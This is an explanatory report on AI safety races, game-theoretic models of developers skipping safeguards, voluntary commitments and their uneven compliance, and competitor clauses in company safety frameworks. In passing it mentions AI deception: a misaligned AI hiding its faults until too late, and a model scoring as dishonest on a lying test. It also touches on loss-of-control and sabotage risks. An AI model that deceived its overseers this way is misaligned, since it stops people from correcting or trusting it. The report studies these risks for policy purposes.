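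When the prize is large, unsafe developers as a group do better than safe ones only if s × (1 − p) > 1, meaning that the extra speed outweighs the danger. But unsafe play can spread by imitation under a much weaker condition, 3 × s × (1 − p) > 1. The factor of three arises because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

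For example, if skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, all developers would be better off if they all acted safely once the risk of disaster exceeded 33%. But imitation favours safety only once the risk exceeds 78%. Between those figures, imitation leads developers to skip safety, which leaves them all worse off.

Han and colleagues also tried a strategy of playing safe at first and then copying the rival's previous move. This reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but here it made no difference, presumably because retaliation comes too late to cancel the unsafe developer's lead. They therefore went on to study penalties and rewards. The result suggests that a company's promise to be careful as long as its rivals are may not keep those rivals careful. However, a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it harmed everybody, playing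 safe would be better for the group at much lower levels of risk.

These models omit factors that could change their results. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but a real company may believe it has reduced its risk to 1% when the true figure is 20%. That company would appear to comply but would count as a defector in the calculation. Neither their model nor that of Han and colleagues includes small accidents that could frighten the whole industry into taking more care. Both also leave out customers, employees and regulators, as well as the possibility that a rival catches up by copying the leader's published methods. The models are therefore more useful for working out what would have to be true for a proposal to work than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

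### Can optional safety research backfire?

Some people think that safety research itself could make matters worse if companies are free to ignore it. The fullest version of the argument is a blog post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The argument has four premises:

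1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Labs with higher safety standards develop AI more slowly.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy, cautious labs adopt more of the safety standards that outsiders propose than reckless labs do.

Suppose researchers show the need for more safeguards but no government requires them. Cautious labs adopt the safeguards and slow down, while reckless labs carry on. Once ahead, the reckless labs attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research, so the gap widens. According to the post, this is worse than a world with weak research and weak policy, where cautious labs make only their own modest checks and stay close enough to retake the lead with a lucky breakthrough. The best case combines strong research with strong policy, so that every lab has to meet the standards.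 The post recommends moving money and people into lobbying, advocacy and policy work.

Other arguments that safety work can do harm would apply even if every developer followed every rule. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* examines the idea that safety measures let AI systems become more powerful before they fail, so the failure does more damage. *When Is AI Safety Research Harmful?* raises the possibility that research which makes AI do what people want also makes companies more willing to deploy it, including systems they wrongly believe are safe.

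The inequality for the race between A and B also applies to the argument about reckless labs, which is a version of that race. The argument's conclusion depends on the size of each effect, but its four premises give only the direction. In the earlier example, research that cut A's risk from 10% to 1% would do harm only if it also cut A's chance of being first from 50% to below 34%. The argument also depends on the leading lab mattering much more than the others. If any lab could cause the disaster, slowing the cautious labs would not make the reckless ones more dangerous unless the reckless ones took more risks in response.

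The post describes the second premise as perhaps the weakest. In support of the premise, it notes that safety tests use computing power, that a failed test can mean tracing the mistake and retraining the model, and that cautious labs may turn down profitable contracts. It also cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which it says prevents federal contractors from using the company's products. But the post acknowledges that the top labs have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Anthropic was still among the leaders in late 2026, so any setbacks from its caution had not yet pushed it out of the leading group.

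The post also lists several possible replies. One is that reckless labs might adopt at least some of the research, which would make them safer too. In the worst case of the earlier example, where A's chance of being first drops to 10%, B's risk would have to fall from 30% to about 22% to keep the total risk from rising. The author doubts that financial incentives would allow such a substantial improvement at a company that skips whatever slows it down.

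Careless labs might also lose more time to failures than caution would have taken. The author answers that an advanced misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late. This seems right for the most serious dangers but is less convincing for ordinary unreliability, which users notice quickly.

Investors and business customers might also prefer safer companies. The author is sceptical, because investors don't seem to be pressing for stronger safety rules, and because the problems that worry businesses, such as data leaks, may have little to do with the risk of extinction.

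The most persuasive reply is that research can reduce the time and computing power that safety requires. The paper mentions this possibility for tests that need less computing power. A lab that replaces a slow test with an equally good fast one speeds up without becoming more dangerous, and even a reckless lab has less reason to refuse a test that takes almost no time or computing power. Much safety research could just as well reduce the alignment tax on requirements that cautious labs already accept, although the second premise treats it as a source of extra requirements.

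Safety measures are optional for cautious labs too, so a lab that wanted to minimise the total risk, and took the race into account, could decline any measure that would reduce its lead too much. Research into optional measures would then slow the lab down harmfully only if it misjudged the race, or if public pressure or its own published commitments obliged it to adopt a measure anyway. Misjudgement is quite likely, since no lab knows very precisely how risky its rivals are or how likely it is to be first. The case for shifting money from research to policy is therefore strongest for safeguards so burdensome that only the most careful labs would adopt them, and weakest for research that makes safeguards easy enough for every lab to adopt.

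## How far AI developers comply in practice

An auditor can use three years of records to replace the assumption of full compliance with a realistic pattern. Since 2023, AI companies have made voluntary safety promises to two American administrations, to governments at a summit in Seoul, and to the European Union. Each set of promises left out some capable developers, and the companies that signed have often done only part of what they promised.

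### Who has signed up

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had signed but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published one.

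Zhipu and Moonshot, which make two of the most capable open-weight models, GLM and Kimi K3, are not among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published frameworks. A company without a published framework may still take precautions, but outsiders have no stated policy to hold it to.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the list. The total is a poor measure of safety coverage, because the safety chapter matters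 only for the few companies with the most advanced models, and many of the signers are small.

Developers that do not sign the Code must still obey the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that they comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So an auditor should not count Meta as noncompliant with the Act merely because it rejected the Code.

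The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the one-page text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The text contained no penalties or timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed.

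*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

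The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December, even if the auditor had not yet examined any models.

| Developer | Published a framework by December 2025 | EU Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | In full | Signed |
| Google | Yes | In full | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | In full | Signed |
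| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Signed by its owner, SpaceX |
| Meta | Yes | Not signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Yes | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Yes | In full | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | In full | Not signed |
| Mistral | No | In full | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | No | Not signed | Not signed |

A company's signature on one set of promises is a poor guide to whether it will sign another. Meta accepted the Accord and refused the Code, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse. An auditor therefore needs a separate compliance pattern for each measure and cannot just sort companies into responsible and irresponsible. The exceptions are the four Chinese developers in the last row, which are absent from every column. The Accord was an American arrangement, so we can infer little from their absence there.

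### What the frameworks commit companies to

Developers commit to much more in some published frameworks than in others. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Seven commit the company to tests that bring out its models' full abilities. Without that commitment, a company could run a weak test, find nothing dangerous and truthfully report that it had followed its framework.

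Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management group SaferAI, examined the same twelve documents in much more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. These four areas count equally, but some criteria within an area carry more weight. A document scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for addressing it in a limited way, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

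Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion.

These percentages rate only the text of each company's framework, not how safe the company is. A company that ignored its detailed promises would still score well, and a vague document would lower a careful company's score. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately chose a demanding standard, which older industries took decades to reach. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

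Some of the lowest scores concern the dangers that matter most to people worried about an AI takeover. OpenAI scored highest for measures against loss of control, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No framework scored above 10% for searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept in terms an outsider could check, because they use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which the company can interpret for itself.

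Protection against model theft varied more than any other kind of safeguard. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including its encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored 0%. This matters for weakest-link risks because a thief who wants a capable model can target the company with the weakest protection.

Frameworks can also get weaker. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its public document while improving what it does internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the company explains the change.

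Other ratings rank the companies differently because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers 33 indicators in six areas, including matters outside the frameworks, and places Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In the SaferAI study, Meta scores 21% and DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework contains firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. The SaferAI scores are more useful to an auditor studying a proposal about written commitments, while a broader index is more relevant to a proposal that depends on research or published test results.

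### Whether companies keep their promises

The longest record of compliance covers eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They searched the public documents of all 16 companies for evidence up to the end of 2024.

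The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each scored at least 60%. Smaller developers and companies that mainly use other firms' models scored lower.

Companies scored particularly badly on protecting unreleased model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored 0%. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. True compliance may well be higher than 17%, because companies have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret, and several signers hardly develop models, so the commitment did not suit them.

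The overall average could also mislead in the other direction. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies published about themselves, and a company could score points for something it would have done anyway. To tell what a promise achieved, an auditor would have to know what the company did before making it.

More recent evidence concerns the companies' own frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, documented at four leading developers.

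The xAI case is the clearest. In its August 2025 framework, the company said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. On that view, the exception does not fit the purpose of the rule. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI had released an earlier model, Grok 4, without the document reporting its test results, though it had committed to sharing them.

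In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's framework, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety report that its misalignment safeguards might appear to fall short. In reply to the Midas Project, it said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

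Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further evaluations, which confirmed that Deep Think was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but the further evaluations may still have met its promise.

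In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, and it published its reasons at length. The company changed its rules rather than breaking them, but anyone auditing a plan that relied on the old commitment should still treat Anthropic as a defector from then on.

We cannot estimate how often companies break their rules from four cases selected by a critic, since that would also require a count of the releases for which they followed them. In their replies, xAI, OpenAI and Google all denied that the rule applied to the model in question. In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided whether the rule applied. When a proposal relies on a company's promise, the auditor should therefore ask who decides whether the promise applies.

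### How far behind the followers are

A developer that ignores a safety measure does less damage while its models are far behind the leading ones. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind, which is a useful starting point because the model is both open-weight and Chinese. If a leading company released a model with a new dangerous ability on 1 January, a comparable open-weight model might arrive in early April. In that case, the leader's safeguards would have protected the public for about three months.

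The true lag could be shorter or longer. A follower might match the leaders sooner in coding than in biology, so the general estimate may be wrong for the ability a proposal concerns. Comparisons of released models also omit any that a company keeps for internal use, so they would understate the lead of a leader that has such models.

A developer behind the leaders can stay close to them with less computing power, partly because reproducing an ability usually takes less than achieving it first. But a shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a company can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. If progress comes to depend more on AI systems doing research, followers could fall further behind.

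For most audits, three months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag between the leading models and the best open-weight models. The calculation is worth repeating with lags of one month and six months, because a plan that works with a six-month lag but fails with a one-month lag depends on a gap that its author probably cannot control.

### Unwilling, unable or late

The remedy for noncompliance depends on its cause. A penalty may persuade a company that is unwilling to comply, but it cannot make a company use a method that nobody has invented. A company that is only behind schedule may just need more time.

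Meta chose not to sign the EU Code after reviewing it carefully, according to Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer (Euronews, 2025). He said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI criticized the chapters it rejected for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Both companies objected to how much the Code required, so more explanation or technical help would probably not have changed their minds, although a narrower Code might have.

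Inability to comply is harder to establish, because outsiders rarely know what a company has tried. One rough test is whether any comparable company already does what the proposal requires. The framework scores allow this comparison for whole areas of risk management. The median score for governance, which includes board committees, risk officers and internal audits, was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing provisions would score 75%. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new provisions.

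A company that copied the best existing provisions would score only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. If so, fining companies for not using them would achieve little, whereas research could help every developer that wanted to comply. The 39% figure is an imperfect guide to what companies can achieve, because a start-up may be unable to afford what Microsoft can, and a practice in one company's framework may not work even at that company.

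Companies can also excuse missing safeguards by citing a real inability to test whether a model needs them, though they could apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI said that its misalignment safeguards were necessary only for models capable of long-range autonomy, but also that it had no robust way to test for that capability.

Lateness explains some of the low scores. Apple scored 13.3% partly because it had signed only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. The AI Office accepted that signers of the EU Code might need time to implement all of its measures, especially those on cybersecurity. xAI published its full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

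Until a company adopts a safety measure, its delay has the same effect as refusal. That may be harmless if the measure deals with a distant danger. But a six-month delay is about twice the lag between the leading models and the best open-weight model, so a dangerous ability could spread to anyone with enough computing power before the late company has its safeguards ready.

Some companies are unwilling to act alone but might comply if their rivals did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous abilities that would have forced a slowdown, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A company in this position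 would probably defect from a voluntary pause but might support a binding one.

### Three patterns to use in an audit

How much a measure costs the company that adopts it seems to be the best guide to which compliance pattern to assume.

The evidence supports assuming that nearly all of the large American developers will adopt easy, visible measures, such as publishing a safety policy or reporting test results, though the quality will be uneven and some will be months late. Smaller developers will take part less often. The Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models will mostly stay out unless a government requires them to join. A proposal that needs only wide participation, such as a scheme for sharing information about attacks, could work with this level of participation.

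Proposals should assume lower compliance with measures that are expensive or delay a release, such as strong protection against theft and thorough testing before every update. One or two leading companies might do most of what the measure requires, while the others adopt a weaker version or decide that it does not apply to an important product. An open-weight developer that never adopted the measure might then release a comparable model about three months later.

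In the five-developer example, suppose four developers adopt the measure partly, which leaves each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth ignores it and has a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34.8%, compared with 4.9% under full compliance. Most audits of serious safety measures should start from a pattern like this, with the auditor's own estimates in place of the invented numbers.

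The third pattern applies to measures that could make a leading company fall behind, such as a long pause in training. An auditor should assume that no leading developer will comply with these for long unless its main rivals have to do the same. The evidence for this is thinner, consisting mainly of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause and the reasons it gave. One company's decision doesn't show what others would do after a serious accident or under a different government. But in Gallagher's judgement, Anthropic had made the strongest commitment of any frontier developer, so anyone who proposes a plan that relies on its competitors holding out longer needs to explain why they would.

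## Company safety frameworks with and without competitor clauses

Most company safety frameworks contain if-then rules that require the company to have safeguards Y in place, or stop work, when a model gains a dangerous ability X. Such a rule implies that the risk from X stays low if the company applies Y to all its models that can do X. For the world as a whole, this is true only if other developers that reach X do something similar.

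Some companies have adopted a *competitor clause*, which makes their safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic has had three different ones since 2023.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI. The framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

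Anthropic's policy initially left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The company later explained that it had expected some of the safeguards at those levels to be beyond any single company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. So the policy relied on outside cooperation from the start, though only at levels that no model had yet reached.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help defend against it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

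The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The first version's exception applied only if someone was on course for disaster, whereas the second required only that a rival be less careful than Anthropic, which is common in this industry.

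The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or already had the stricter safeguards. The exception was in a footnote that many readers missed.

Anthropic also changed its rules as they began to constrain it. In a review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It argued that weapon-makers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model.

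On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to set out the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. The company admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it published a new policy without that threshold. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost little information. But an auditor should give less weight to a commitment that the company can rewrite just before it would apply.

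### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless it could keep the risk acceptable. The policy now separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

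The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which developers could together reach a good result that none can reach alone. The level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now states the assumption that other developers would comply, which was unstated in the main text of the old policy.

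The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations grows with the danger the models pose. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer show that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on the company's chief executive and security at level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute.

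Anthropic's plans for the same threshold include ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but not reaching RAND's level 4. Anthropic therefore plans mostly research, monitoring and reporting for the most dangerous models, whatever happens elsewhere.

Two new documents support the plans. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. The company grades its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

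### What Anthropic has to know about its rivals

Appendix A of version 3.4 (July 2026) describes three situations in which Anthropic commits to more. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

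To apply this clause, Anthropic has to know what its rivals lack. Published models are little help, because a rival may be using a stronger one internally or be halfway through training one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic told prospective investors it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, so it is unlikely to notice a rival's acceleration any sooner.

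The clause also depends on the word "soon", which Appendix A does not define. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind. If "soon" means within one month, Anthropic would have to hold back for up to two months. If it means within six months, the clause would never apply.

Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' overall level of protection if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. In that case, it will delay its own work until it can provide that protection.

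Here Anthropic needs to identify every relevant competitor and see each one's internal safeguards, including its secret security arrangements. The commitment stops applying if even one competitor is careless. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the condition would have only about a 33% chance of holding.

If every leading company adopted this clause and nothing else, two outcomes would be stable. In one, all of them would have strong safeguards, and each would have to keep them because the others did. In the other, none would have strong safeguards, so no company's clause would apply, and the clauses would do little to get safeguards adopted.

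If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it for a similar cost or less, it promises to make "a significant effort" to do at least as well. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

This clause, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", requires much less knowledge. Anthropic has to understand one measure at one company, how well it works and roughly what it costs. For example, if Amazon's detailed account of how it protects model weights described better security than Anthropic's at a similar cost, the clause would apply even if every other developer had no security at all.

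Anthropic justifies the rewrite by describing a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. Neither of the two clauses that could delay a model covers this situation, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A does not cover, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to do so, but the decision would depend on its judgement at the time.

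### After Anthropic met its AI research threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to still be the latest. Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution.

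Anthropic had long said it was below the threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed it already, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still "evaluating the implications".

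The announcement makes Appendix A relevant because the clear-lead clause covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But by early December, Anthropic does not appear to have said that any of the three cases applied.

Its other statements suggest that the two delaying cases do not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies were "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that believes this would struggle to find clear evidence of a lasting lead. There is also no strong evidence that all of its close competitors could show that they had contained the risk, since no company's framework came near full marks when SaferAI scored them in 2025. The matching clause could apply at any time, because it does not depend on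 the threshold.

Regardless of what its competitors do, Anthropic must give a Risk Report to at least one outside reviewer if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. The reviewer will see nearly all of the report and publish an assessment.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction to Anthropic's current one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

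OpenAI thus starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them if there is evidence that a rival is careless, much as Anthropic could under its second version. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has started with weaker safeguards and added to them if there is evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's safeguards then stay in place, but Anthropic's extra commitments don't take effect.

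Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the three. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify in that sentence how many others, how similar their protocols had to be, or how far its own protection could fall, so an outsider could not use the sentence to show that Google had misapplied the exception.

### How a moving baseline raises the risk

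These clauses are based on the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company may argue that releasing a similar one adds little risk. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that its own systems' risks are relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but it can go wrong when several companies use it in turn. Suppose criminals always choose the least protected model available, which therefore determines the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The chance is 1% before companies A, B and C release anything, and each company allows a release to add at most two percentage points to the risk at the time.

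| Step | Risk before | Risk after | Marginal risk reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases a model | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| B releases a less protected model | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| C releases a still less protected model | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| A weakens its safeguards to C's level | 7% | 7% | None |
| B does the same | 7% | 7% | None |

Every company has kept its rule, yet the risk is seven times as high as at the start. The increase is also hard to reverse. Once all three are at C's level, any one of them could restore its safeguards without reducing the risk, because criminals would switch to the other two. Each company's safeguards would therefore look pointless in a marginal analysis. If all three had measured risk against the original 1%, A's release would have added all the risk the rules allowed, and B and C would have had to protect their models at least as well as A did.

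OpenAI's fourth condition, which requires a company to stay more protective than the rival it cites, would prevent part of this. A company that followed it could never become the new least protective developer, so if A, B and C all followed it, none of them could start the decline in safeguards. All three could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of a fourth company that ignored the condition.

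The argument from marginal risk is much weaker for a loss of control over AI, because a second dangerous system adds another way to lose control. If one company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second with an independent 20% chance adds 16 percentage points to the total. If the second company's chance were 1%, it would add less than one point. Care at the second company therefore reduces the total risk by almost as much as it would if the first company were careful too.

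Williams and Freund also point out that a company wanting to use an escape clause has a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. Anthropic has added some checks. If it considers the risk across the industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. These rules would make a rising baseline more visible but do not limit how far it can rise.

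### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic and its critics agree that its new policy moved away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change in the policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 security, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

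This third reason justifies only part of what Anthropic left out of its unilateral commitments. A company cannot reasonably promise level 5 if nobody can achieve it. But Anthropic also left out level 4, and RAND's remark about level 5 does not show that level 4 is unachievable. If a company could provide level 4 but would fall behind by doing so, the obstacle is competition rather than feasibility.

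Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thinks people mistakenly believed that the company was making its commitments irrevocable. He also says that the old rules created pressure to judge models safe.

The November announcement partly supports that last argument. With less at stake, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold based on a forecast, even though the policy would have let it dispute the evidence for longer. But it did so only after METR had publicly questioned its earlier judgement, so outside scrutiny may have mattered as much as the new rules.

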